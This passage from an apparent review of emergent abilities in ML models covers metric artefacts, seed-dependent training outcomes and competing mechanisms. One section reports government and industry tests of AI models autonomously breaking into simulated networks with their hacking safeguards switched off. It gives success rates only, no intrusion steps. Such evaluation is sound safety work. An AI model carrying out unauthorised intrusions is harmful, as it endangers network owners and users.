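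Wei and colleagues also objected that all-or-nothing scoring of the final answer doesn't explain why the intermediate steps start to improve. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, mentions evidence of emergence under continuous metrics. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from several studies that a careful choice of metric reduces the irregularity in test scores but doesn't eliminate it. In some experiments, repeated training runs split into two groups even under a continuous metric.

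A smooth curve isn't evidence against staging either. In three-digit addition, the network that has learned column sums but not carrying always gets the last digit right, the middle digit 55% of the time and the leading part about 50% of the time. It averages 68% per part and gets about 30% of answers entirely right. A network without this structure that gets each part right 68% of the time, independently of the others, would get about 32% of answers entirely right. Exact match and the average number of wrong digits would not clearly distinguish the two networks, but separate scores for each column would, as would comparing sums with and without carrying.

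### Comparing different models

The gaps between model sizes also affect how sudden an onset looks. The two largest GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could test had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold difference. According to the power law for three-digit addition, accuracy would rise from about 1% to 80% between them. It would be 31% at 30 billion parameters and 59% at 70 billion, so a study with more models between these sizes would have shown a gradual climb.

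A logarithmic compute axis can make steady growth look like a sudden, late gain. Suppose accuracy is proportional to compute and reaches 80% at 10²⁴ operations. Models at 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations then score 0.08%, 0.8%, 8% and 80%. These scores lie on a straight line when the compute axis is linear, but on a logarithmic axis the first two are almost at zero and the curve rises steeply to the last.

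In multiple-choice tests, guessing makes small amounts of knowledge hard to detect. A model that can answer 4% of the questions and guesses the rest among four options scores 28% on average instead of 25%. With 100 questions, the sampling error is about 4.5 percentage points, larger than this 3-point difference, and detecting it reliably takes more than 800 questions.

A model's score also depends on the format of the test. A model may give the right answer a high probability as ordinary text but be unable to match it to a lettered option. Its score would then rise when it learned the format, even if it had known the answers much earlier. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compares results from two widely used testing systems. The systems differed in their prompts, in whether the model had to choose from a list or complete a text, and, for some tasks,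 in the number of answer options. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, results from one system rose and fell irregularly with scale, while results from the other followed a clean curve. The models also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

Model families also differ in their training data and methods. Wei and colleagues identified 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion scored near chance. The PaLM model had also used less training compute. They suggest that training on more code and more languages than LaMDA, or splitting numbers into digits, may have helped PaLM. No one had tested these causes separately, because training models of that size for each one would have cost too much.

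Later training can also move an onset. The first models to benefit from fine-tuning on written instructions had 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got a similar effect with 11 billion by using a different architecture. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that such training can change test scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute, the compute used for the initial training on general text. It also notes that some models are trained on the test task itself. If developers prepare newer models for a test more thoroughly than older ones, the effect of that preparation will look like an effect of scale when scores are plotted against pretraining compute.

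### Pretraining loss as the horizontal axis

Some researchers avoid choosing between parameters, data and compute by plotting test scores against pretraining loss. Wei and colleagues plotted MMLU scores for Gopher and Chinchilla against loss on Wikipedia articles, and the rise looked much the same as when they plotted the scores against compute. Lourie and colleagues summarise later work, including a 2024 paper by Du, Zeng and others on emergent abilities "from the loss perspective". Models that reach the same loss tend to have similar test scores, even if they differ in size and amount of training text. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, this also holds across architectures and tokenizers (the rules for splitting text into tokens), as long as the models learn from the same kind of text.

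The pattern matters for staged learning because the theorems give thresholds in numbers of examples. If the number of examples alone determined when a skill appeared, a small model trained on more text would have the skill before a large model trained on less, even at equal loss. The observed pattern suggests that model size and data can substitute for each other, at least for average scores on broad tests. Individual skills may still depart from the pattern, since those scores average over many skills.

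Plotting capability against loss also distorts how sudden a gain looks. In the formula Microsoft fitted to its MAI models, raising compute from 10²² to 10²³ operations lowers the loss by 0.14, but raising it from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ lowers the loss by only 0.06. An improvement spread over a tenfold increase in compute therefore takes up less than half as much of the loss axis at the larger scale, and looks more than twice as steep.

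A model's loss also depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the researchers measured loss on C4, but later when they measured it on computer code. The loss at which a skill starts to improve can therefore depend on text unrelated to the skill.

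### How well researchers can forecast test scores

A smooth curve can be impossible to forecast. Suppose three models, each ten times larger than the last, succeed on 0.10%, 0.30% and 0.89% of questions. An S-shaped curve that levels off at 100% fits these scores exactly. One that levels off at 20% gives 0.10%, 0.30% and 0.87%. Detecting the difference in the third score would take hundreds of thousands of questions. Six models later, the first curve is at 87% and the second is at 19%. Neither curve has a jump, but we couldn't tell from the early scores which one is right.

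Lourie and colleagues measured how often a simple forecast works. They reanalysed 46 tests from a study by Gadre and others, in which the standard formula is

score = a·e^(cx) + b.

Here x measures how badly the model predicts a held-out text, and a, b and c are constants fitted to each test. Scores followed this pattern closely on 18 of the 46 tests, or 39%. On the other 28, they fell with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, varied too much, or rose along an S-shaped curve.

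Among the other 61%, only the S-shaped group resembles a sudden gain, and an S-shaped curve is itself smooth. Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers run the tests. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a group of models with a narrow range of losses, but it did show one among models with a wider range. Another test had wrong answers in its scoring key, and Lourie and colleagues excluded it.

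More controlled comparisons give better forecasts. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites 2025 work by Krajewski and others in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in training compute, so researchers could use small models to predict the scores of larger ones. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens, not just its average loss. Over 66 tests, the predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for fitted S-shaped curves. The method also worked on model families and tests that were not in its training data.

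An average error that small can still hide a missed jump, because a 50-point error on one of the 66 tests would add only 0.76 points to the average. The method also relies on accuracy scores from earlier in training, which contain little information about a skill on which the model still scores at chance. A successful forecast of this kind also doesn't identify the mechanism behind a jump.

### A recent case: breaking into a simulated network

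In December 2026, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The report describes tests of OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. The models had to break in without human help, and the designers had not planted a route for them to find. Both GPT-6 models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

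| Model | Successful runs | Median time to succeed | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports the times and costs. The five hours in its title refers to the fastest run, not a typical one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

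The test conditions limit what the scores mean. The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and the network had automated defences but no security team responding to the attack. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the designers intended. The models had no login credentials, but in effect they began with a foothold in the network. The scores therefore don't measure how often the models would have succeeded from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

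Each run is scored all-or-nothing on a long chain of actions, so a change from no successes to only successes may make the gain look more sudden than it was. Twelve successes in twelve runs are also compatible with a true success rate of about 78%, which would produce that result one time in twenty. Thesis9 reports that, according to the institute, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

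The solving times show how much such a limit can matter. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same success rate, but the median solving time fell by nearly two thirds from the first model to the second. With a limit of 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least six of its eleven completed runs, while GPT-6.2 Astra would still have succeeded in at least half of its completed runs.

A measure of partial progress would show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came. Thesis9's detailed account gives success rates, times and costs for Zero Energy, but no such measure. The network has no planted route, so there is no single list of steps to count, but evaluators could still record milestones such as the first stolen password or the first machine under the model's control.

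The AI Security Institute did count steps on an easier network called The Last Ones, where the attack has 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, also from Anthropic, finished in 3 of 10 attempts, while its average was 22 steps, 38% higher.

Other tests of the two OpenAI generations also show a less abrupt change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, gives success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra on a set of multi-step attack scenarios. On separate tasks involving real software and hardware, success rose from 14% to 63% at the easy level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level, while neither model solved any task at the highest level. These averages can still include abrupt changes on single tasks. If each model either always or never succeeded on a given scenario, the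 rise from 27% to 59% would mean that at least 32% of the scenarios had switched from never to always.

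## Repeated training: how much of the jump is chance

Most plots of test score against model size use one training run per point. A second run from different starting weights might have produced a different score, much as the onset of individual skills in Pythia varied with the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured this variation by training small transformers hundreds of times at each size.

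### Hundreds of runs at each size

The experiments used two tasks, with 250 seeds per model size for counting and 200 for addition. In counting, the model receives two numbers and writes out every number from the first to the second. In addition, it writes the sum in reverse order, with hints that help it match up the digits. Counting examples were up to 30 long in training and 60 in the test, and addition examples were up to 35 in training and 40 in the test. To pass, a model had to learn a procedure that works beyond the lengths it had seen.

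At many model sizes, the addition runs fell into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. As the models grew, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. But the most common score jumped from low to high.

The smallest models never succeeded at addition. Successful runs first appeared at three layers when each layer had eight attention heads, and at two heads per layer when the model had six layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs at these sizes still failed, and only larger models usually succeeded. If each size is trained only once, the first success can therefore come at a size well above the minimum needed to learn the skill.

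All the one-layer counting models, whatever their width, were nearly perfect at the trained lengths but failed at length 60. In four-layer counting models, the share of successful runs first fell and then rose as width increased, while the average score of the successful runs kept improving.

### What one run per size would show

Suppose a failed training run scores 0%, a successful one scores 90%, and the chance of success rises from 20% to 80% as model size increases tenfold. The average score then climbs steadily from 18% to 72%. A researcher who trains one model at each end of the range has a 64% chance of seeing the score jump from 0% to 90%, a 32% chance of no change, and a 4% chance of a drop from 90% to 0%.

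If five model sizes have success chances of 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%, training each size once gives a single clean jump 42% of the time. The jump can fall between any two neighbouring sizes, and its position is weak evidence of what a model of that size can learn. In another 55% of cases, the curve goes down at least once.

Zhao and colleagues found in their counting data that one seed gave an abrupt breakthrough and another gave nearly linear improvement, with the same training data and settings. Using the same seed at every model size doesn't make the runs comparable, because it produces unrelated starting weights in models of different shapes, so each point on a curve is in effect a separate random draw.

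### Language models with new upper layers

Because training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, Zhao and colleagues took two already trained models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained all the parameters further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They report 80 reinitialisations per mixture, although an appendix gives 20, apparently for the larger model.

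| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% accuracy |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Above 20% | All runs at about 25% or above |

Random guessing gives 25%, so a score near 0% means the model failed to produce valid answers. The gap between the groups therefore mainly reflects whether the model learned the answer format, though models in the better runs also recovered some knowledge. With 10% MMLU questions, the larger model scored at or above the guessing level in every run. It also went through its training data five times, compared with two for the smaller model, so size may not be the only reason.

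Reinitialising the last layers only approximates independent training, because all the runs inherited the same lower layers and any intermediate representations learned in the original training. The experiment shows that relearning a format can succeed or fail by chance, but not how often a model trained from scratch would acquire the knowledge behind the answers.

### Two groups under a continuous metric

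Zhao and colleagues found that the runs' losses on MMLU questions also formed separate groups, and they checked this with Hartigan's dip test. This suggests that all-or-nothing scoring did not create the two groups. If it had, runs that differed only slightly would have ended up on opposite sides of a pass mark, and their losses would have formed one group.

The test starts from a curve showing the share of runs at or below each score. If the scores have a single peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. If they have two, the curve flattens between the peaks and then steepens again. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the observed curve and the closest curve that single-peaked scores could produce. If the scores for the 10% mixture had only one peak, a dip as large as the observed one would occur less than 0.1% of the time.

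For addition, the continuous metric was the largest token loss in each answer, averaged over the test examples, and it also split the runs into two groups. This metric emphasises the worst error in each answer, and a steep continuous metric can itself separate similar runs. But on MMLU, the loss revealed groups among the weakest models that didn't show up in accuracy, while the distribution of general training loss across 80 runs had a single smooth peak. The choice of metric alone doesn't explain these results.

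### How a random start becomes a random delay

One would expect the runs to split into two groups, as they do, if each run either finds a necessary step or misses it. A data threshold alone doesn't predict this split, because if all runs shared one threshold, models of the same size with the same amount of data would succeed or fail together. The theorems on staged learning describe typical behaviour for a very large number of inputs, where nearly every run succeeds once it has enough examples.

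The starting weights can break this uniformity. In *Escaping mediocrity*, Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) calculated how long a network takes to leave a plateau when the label is the square of the input's component along one hidden direction. A random neuron starts almost at right angles to that direction, and its small chance overlap grows exponentially, so the escape time depends only on the logarithm of the starting overlap.

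Their formula for a single neuron predicts modest variation between runs. With 3,000 inputs, a run slower than 90% of runs takes about 2.1 times as long to remove a tenth of the excess loss as a run faster than 90%. With a million inputs, the ratio is 1.5. Noise from the choice of training examples changes the time very little, and a wider network shortens it only by a constant factor. This target has a threshold of about d log d examples for d inputs, but no group of runs fails permanently.

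Chance matters more when the starting signal is weaker. For the fourth Hermite polynomial, a neuron's search time is inversely proportional to the square of its initial overlap. If gradient noise is negligible, the same comparison between slow and fast starts shows that a single neuron's search takes about 170 times as long from the slow start. The search is shorter in a wide network because the neuron with the largest initial overlap finishes first.

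Measured delays can vary considerably even among a few runs. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of plateau length across three seeds was between 22% and 71% of the average. It attributes the variation to the random time needed to find a shallow way out of the plateau.

### When a late run never succeeds

If the delay before the jump varies randomly between training runs, a deadline splits the runs into two groups, those that jump before it and those that don't. The end of training is one such deadline. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, found another, which the network creates by memorising its training data.

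The data set contains K items, each with a random label of +1 or −1. Every training sequence shows 100 items with their labels and then repeats one of the items without its label. The network can either memorise all K labels or learn to find the earlier copy and read off its label. Only copying works on new items. Small transformers memorised when K was well below 10,000 and copied when it was well above.

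To copy, attention has to favour the matching item, and the network has to use the label it finds there. Let β be the strength of the matching and w the weight given to the label. Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model gives

dw/dt = (c/N)(e^β − c₂w) and dβ/dt = (c/N)we^β,

where N is the number of items in the context and c₂ is between 0 and 1. The factor c measures how much error memorisation has left to correct. As with the paired parameters in Nam and colleagues' model, β and w speed up each other's growth, so progress is slow at first and then abrupt. If the network can't memorise, copying takes a time of about N√(2π)·e^(−β₀), where β₀ is the random starting value of β. Ordinary variation in β₀ then gives a long tail of late onsets.

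Memorisation gradually removes the error that drives a model to learn copying. If c decays exponentially with time constant T, a run that would take 0.5T without memorisation takes 0.7T, one that would take 0.9T takes 2.3T, and one that would take T or more never learns to copy. Few runs succeed late, which leaves a gap between early successes and permanent failures. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 seeds near the transition and found such a gap.

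This theory connects a data threshold with random outcomes. The time available before memorisation is complete grew as about K^0.7, so each run has its own threshold in K, proportional to e^(−β₀/0.7). Each run would still either learn to copy or fail, but if β₀ varied among runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the share that learned to copy would rise from 20% to 80% as K increased 3.3-fold.

Uneven label counts also made success more likely. In most sequences, one label is slightly more common, so reading labels helps a little even before the network can find the right item, and this pushes w in the right direction. When Nguyen and Reddy used sequences with exactly 50 labels of each kind, many more runs failed. So an easier skill can make a harder one more reliable. However, this network has only one attention layer, and the threshold comes from competition with memorisation, not from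 the data needed to recover an intermediate representation.

### Lucky units and minimum capacity

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, give an exact example of the gap between the smallest network that can solve a task and the size at which networks usually solve it. Their inputs lie near four points, with those near μ and −μ in one class and those near ν and −ν in the other. A two-layer network can solve the task with four hidden units, one for each point.

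At a random start, each unit is equally likely to head towards any of the four points. Training succeeds only if every point gets at least one unit. For K units, the probability of this is

1 − 4(3/4)^K + 6(1/2)^K − 4(1/4)^K.

| Hidden units | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 | 9% |
| 7 | 51% |
| 8 | 62% |
| 16 | 96% |

The formula applies in the limit of many inputs and little noise, and 500 simulated runs with four units matched it. Four units are enough to represent the solution, but most runs succeed only when there are seven or more. Because the probability of success doesn't tend to 0 or 1 as the number of inputs grows, chance remains important in very large problems. The four units work in parallel, so the variation between runs doesn't require a sequence of stages.

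Luck can also affect how much data a network needs. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) trained two-layer networks on sparse parity with fixed data sets, using 50 runs for each combination of width and data set size. Wider networks succeeded more often and needed fewer examples, because each neuron has its own data requirement, set by its starting weights, and the network needs only a few neurons with low requirements. If each neuron has a one in a thousand chance of needing no more data than the data set provides, and one such neuron is enough, a network with 223 neurons succeeds 20% of the time and one with 1,609 succeeds 80% of the time.

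More data usually allows less lucky neurons to succeed, so the share of successful runs tends to rise with the size of the data set too, though Edelman and colleagues sometimes saw it fall. *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (2026) reports such a rise on another parity task. Half of the runs succeeded with about 349 examples for a convolutional network and about 1,111 for a transformer. The transformer's share of successful runs rose over a wider range of data set sizes, even though single runs could improve abruptly.

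### Whether the missing piece is a stage

Zhao and colleagues recorded the scores of their addition models but not the contents of the models' hidden layers, so their results can't show whether the failing runs lacked an intermediate representation or had learned something else.

In another of their experiments, they trained small language models to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a simpler rule, which moves the first one. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary verb is "doesn't" but the main one is "does". With six layers, most runs scored 100% on such sentences because they had learned the correct rule, and some scored 0% because they had learned the simpler one. With three layers, most runs scored around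 70% because they applied neither rule consistently.

*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes a case closer to staged learning. Some runs found a two-stage method that also sorts longer lists, while others found a single-stage method that doesn't. Seeds split about evenly between the two methods when the starting weights were very small, but nearly all runs found the single-stage method when they were very large. Chance can decide whether a network learns a staged solution, but the other runs missed it because a single-stage method was also available, not because they lacked data for the first stage.

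In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) directly tested whether earlier learning shortens a random wait, again using parity. Dong trained transformers on some of the relevant bits, then measured how long they took to learn the rest. A five-bit parity with three bits missing took 1.19 to 1.37 times as long as a three-bit parity with all three missing. Dong estimates that each missing bit multiplies the wait on this task by at least 11, so if the wait had depended on the total number of bits, the five-bit parity would have taken over 100 times as long.

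Parts that a network has already learned can therefore make a jump happen sooner, as staged learning requires. However, the bits are parallel parts of one parity, not successive steps. Dong's physical explanation treats the jump as a rare random event and assumes that training explores enough that the result no longer depends on where it started. Dong acknowledges that this assumption is unproved for transformers. The assumption also fits poorly with the sparse parity experiments of Barak and colleagues, where the starting weights largely determined how long each run took.

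## Other mechanisms that produce sudden onsets, and how to tell them apart

Differences between seeds can explain why some runs succeed and others fail, but not why a successful run improves so abruptly. Staged learning is one explanation. The other main ones are that the task needs several independent skills at once, that scattered facts link up, that a general solution replaces a shortcut, and that the model becomes large enough to keep a rare skill.

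### Needing every component at once

If a task needs several component skills that improve gradually and independently, its success rate is the product of the skills' success rates. It therefore rises late, just as accuracy on whole answers does when every token has to be right.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied this effect in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Each image showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. The training set contained large red circles and the three kinds of object that differed from them in one property. The models then had to draw a small blue triangle, which they had never seen. Three classifiers estimated the probabilities that the shape, colour and size were right, and the researchers multiplied these to get a score.

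The score that multiplied together the accuracies for shape, size and colour stayed low and then rose suddenly around the 40th pass through the training data. An additive score, which gave separate credit for each property, rose more smoothly. The models drew roughly the right shapes and sizes by the 4th pass, but colours were still mostly red at the 10th. Once two of the three factors are close to 1, the product is about equal to the third, so multiplication can't have made the final rise much steeper. The composite skill appeared only when its slowest component, colour, improved, and the experiment doesn't explain why that happened when it did.

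Okawa and colleagues also give a simple formula for the probability that a model has learned all n components after t steps. If the model has a fixed chance p of learning each component at every step, this probability is (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n. The table shows how many steps it takes to learn all the components when p = 1%.

| Components needed | 10% chance of having all | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
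| 1 | 10 steps | 69 | 229 |
| 3 | 62 | 157 | 335 |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 454 |

More components lengthen the flat stretch but don't speed up the rise. Going from 10% to 90% takes 219 steps with one component and about 296 with ten. The rise looks sharper only relative to the time already spent, as on a logarithmic axis.

This formula differs from staged learning mainly in that the model can learn the components in any order, and learning one has no effect on the others.

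The formula also assumes that the model learns the components as separate skills, which doesn't always happen. When trained on a different set of four classes, the diffusion model drew small triangles instead of small circles, and further training on the missing classes didn't reliably fix this.

Performance on a composite task may be hard to forecast even if every component improves predictably. The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* points out that for many real tasks, particularly those involving reasoning, nobody knows the right list of components before a model has solved the task.

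*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) applies a related idea to whole language models. It assumes that understanding a passage of text takes a random combination of skills, and that the model's excess loss, the part above the unavoidable uncertainty of language, falls with scale as the usual formulas predict. Tenfold scaling then roughly halves the excess loss. The paper proves that the performance it can guarantee on pairs of skills after this scaling is as good as the performance it can guarantee on single skills before it. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to groups of four.

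A simple calculation gives the same pattern. If a model has an independent 10% chance of failing at each skill, it fails on 19% of pairs. Halving that chance to 5% reduces failures on pairs to 9.75%. The theorem doesn't need independent errors. Because passages mix skills at random, a small set of failed passages can't contain a large share of the passages for many different skills.

10,000 skills can form about 400 trillion groups of four, so a model that handles a substantial share of them must be combining skills in ways it never saw in training. But Arora and Goyal take the scaling laws as given and don't analyse training. Their theory predicts steady progress from single skills to pairs to larger groups. They note that most tasks improve gradually with scale and prefer the term "slow emergence".

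### Linking up scattered facts

Percolation theory studies how separate clusters merge into one large cluster as random links accumulate. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) uses it to explain how a transformer learns which words can go together.

They created an artificial language with 900 entities, such as "man" or "telephone", and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. An entity can have only properties from its own class, and the training sentences paired each entity with about 15% of these. The model saw new sentences at every step. It learned to generate sentences, unscramble them and write sentences containing given words.

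After about 100 steps, the model was producing grammatical sentences. At around 1,000 steps, its accuracy in matching subjects and objects with suitable verbs jumped from almost zero to nearly perfect, and it soon improved at the other two tasks. The loss dropped at the same time, so the scoring rule didn't create the jump. After about 10,000 steps, a third phase began, in which accuracy in matching entities with descriptions rose from just above 10% to 30–35%. Memorising the training pairs could give at most 20%, so the model must have generalised to some pairs it hadn't seen.

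The percolation model covers this third phase. Suppose the training text describes a man and a lawyer as tall, and the man as stoic. A chain of links runs from "lawyer" through "tall" and "man" to "stoic", which suggests that a lawyer can be stoic too. When there are few links, most chains are short, but once the number of links passes a threshold, one cluster connects a large part of the class.

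For E entities and K properties, the threshold is about √(EK) links. A class in this language has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so it needs about 402 of the 162,000 possible links. Each entity then has about 4.5 properties, and each property leads to about 0.22 other entities, so each entity leads to about one other entity. The chains die out if there are fewer links and keep spreading if there are more. Just above the threshold, the large cluster grows in proportion to the number of extra links, so the theory predicts a bend in the learning curve instead of a vertical jump.

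The formula also predicts that quadrupling the number of properties will double the number of steps before the third phase. When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, the onset for matching entities with descriptions moved as predicted, while the timing of the two earlier phases did not change.

Other results don't fit as well. For unscrambling sentences with descriptions, the onset grew as K^1.5, so quadrupling K delayed it eightfold. With twice as many entities, the exponent was close to 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for either exponent. The theory also doesn't predict the absolute position of the onset. All ten classes together need only about 4,000 links, and after 10,000 batches of sentences the model had almost certainly seen many more.

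Percolation doesn't involve stages, because all the links are of the same kind and can form in any order. The two earlier phases look more like staged learning, since the model learned to match verbs just as its grammar reached its best level. But the researchers didn't test whether the later improvement depended on grammar by preventing the model from learning grammar.

### Replacing a shortcut with a general solution

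In 2022, Power and colleagues described a delayed kind of generalisation they called grokking. A typical task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A 97-hour clock has 9,409 possible sums. A network trained repeatedly on some of them soon gets all of those right but keeps failing on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the rest rises quickly.

The network can fit the training set either by storing the sums one by one or by representing each number as an angle on a circle and adding the angles. Zhao describes how the network may reach the first solution early and then move slowly towards the second, helped by weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Measurements of the hidden layers show that the wave patterns needed for the second solution grow stronger before accuracy on new sums improves. The delay before this improvement is clearest with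 a moderate amount of training data. With too little data, the network only memorises the sums, and with plenty it learns the rule without much delay.

Zhao also reviews another explanation, in which the network first fits the training set with nearly fixed features, as a kernel method does, and only later learns features suited to the task.

Most of the evidence for grokking comes from networks trained many times on the same small data sets. Lubana and colleagues argue that explanations based on a fully memorised training set are unlikely to apply when nearly every example is new, as in their experiment. A shortcut that works on most new text could still delay a more general solution, but that claim needs separate evidence.

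Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose one formula for all such delays. Let V_sc be the sum of the squared weights in the shortcut solution and V_st the same sum in the general one. If the shortcut needs larger weights, weight decay gradually pushes the network away from it. The delay is then proportional to

log(V_sc/V_st)/(ηλ),

where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Doubling λ halves the delay, and raising the ratio of the two sums from 3 to 27 triples it. With very weak decay, the shortcut lasts until training ends. With very strong decay, the network can't fit the data at all.

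They tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with coloured borders that served as a shortcut to the right class. When the border matched the class in half of the training images, the network classified 78% of borderless images correctly. Accuracy on borderless images fell to 58.5% when the border matched in 95% of training images, and to 10% (chance) when it always matched. A good enough shortcut can therefore stop a network from learning anything more general.

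The experiments provide little support for the formula. The delay did not vary with λ as predicted. Networks with weak decay, which should have kept the shortcut, got 58% to 69% of borderless images right, while those with intermediate decay got only 55% to 58%. Two larger networks differed only in how they rescaled their internal activity. Their weights both shrank by about two thirds, but accuracy was 50.5% in one and 78.1% in the other, so shrinking weights are not enough to cause the switch. Two other image sets showed no delayed switch. Truong and Truong report full agreement only for modular arithmetic and leave the details to a separate paper.

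The argument is also inconsistent. The formula requires the shortcut to have larger weights, but Truong and Truong assume its weights are smaller when they explain why networks reach it first, and again when they extend the theory to language models. If the weights were smaller, weight decay would favour the shortcut and there would be no switch. They present the extension as an untested conjecture, in which larger models switch sooner and so finish switching before training ends. It predicts that the overall size of the weights should peak and begin to fall before the skill appears, which is easy to check.

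### Competing for capacity

A model may also be too small to learn a skill that it could learn if trained on that skill alone. Huang and colleagues rank features by frequency multiplied by strength. According to them, a network can learn a rare feature only if it is wide enough that this feature outranks the weakest common feature it would otherwise keep. If the product for the jth common feature is 1/j², a rare feature with a product of 0.0001 needs a width of about 100. Halving the rare feature's frequency raises the required width to about 141. As the model grows, the loss on the rare task stays flat until the model reaches the required width, then starts to fall.

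The usual scaling formula implies a similar limit for the average loss. Huang and colleagues write this loss as L₀ + A/N^0.46 + B/D^0.51, where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and L₀, A and B are constants. If developers divide a large model's compute optimally between size and data, then under this formula a model with about a quarter as many parameters could match its loss with unlimited data. A model smaller than that could not match it with any amount of data. The formula doesn't show which skills the smaller model would lack.

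How much capacity data gets depends on more than its frequency and loss. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026), models learned from text in several separate encodings, much like languages with no words in common. The encodings competed for capacity, and the data with the most recognisable structure appeared to get the most. With about a billion parameters and eight encodings, models learned to translate between the encodings when translation pairs made up 6% of the training data, but the plateau in the loss ended only when they made up half. A model can therefore learn to translate between two encodings and still store the same content separately for each.

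Limited capacity is easy to confuse with limited data, because adding tasks without enlarging the training set leaves fewer examples for each task. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) separates the two effects in small transformers that must infer which task a prompt requires. A group of minor tasks shared 10% of the training data. As their number grew, the models switched from retrieving stored tasks to inferring tasks another way. The switch came at about 32 minor tasks in the narrowest models and about 390 in models 16 times as wide. When each minor task kept a fixed share of the data, the switch did not occur even with 256 tasks. The shrinking amount of data per task therefore caused the switch, and width affected only the number of tasks at which it happened.

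### Five tests

The table gives each account's predictions, assuming its mechanism acts alone. In the fourth row, m is the number of rules per symbol in a random grammar and L is its number of levels.

| Test | Staged learning | Need for all components | Percolation | Replacement of a shortcut | Competition for capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the jump survive a continuous metric? | Yes, if the early stages barely change the score | No, unless a component itself jumps | Yes, as a bend | Yes | Yes, as a bend in the curve against model size |
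| Do components come first? | Yes, in a fixed order | Yes, in any order | Yes, as single facts in any order | Not necessarily; the shortcut comes first | Not necessarily; common and strong features come first |
| Does supplying the intermediate step in training move the onset? | Yes, if that step is the bottleneck | Somewhat, because one requirement is gone | Yes, if it reveals which facts belong together | Yes, if it makes the general solution easier to find | Only if it frees capacity |
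| Does the onset move with the number of levels or rules? | Yes, as m^L for classifying strings from a random grammar | Slowly, with the logarithm of the number of components | As √(EK), regardless of levels | Only through the size of the weights | Only through the number and strength of the features |
| Does a shallow network of equal size need far more data? | Yes, if depth makes the stages learnable | No | No prediction | No prediction | No, if its capacity is the same |

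The first two tests separate the accounts poorly. A jump that still appears under a continuous metric counts against the account based on a product of smoothly improving skills, but it fits all the others. The metric also has to suit the task. Lubana and colleagues point out that, for the sum 10 + 11, a score based on the average error per digit treats 22 and 11 as equally good answers, although 22 is much closer to 21. On the second test, three of the five accounts predict that components appear before the composite skill, so finding this order, as Liu and colleagues did for most of their composite tasks, doesn't distinguish among those three. A clear case of a composite skill appearing before a component it needs would count against all three.

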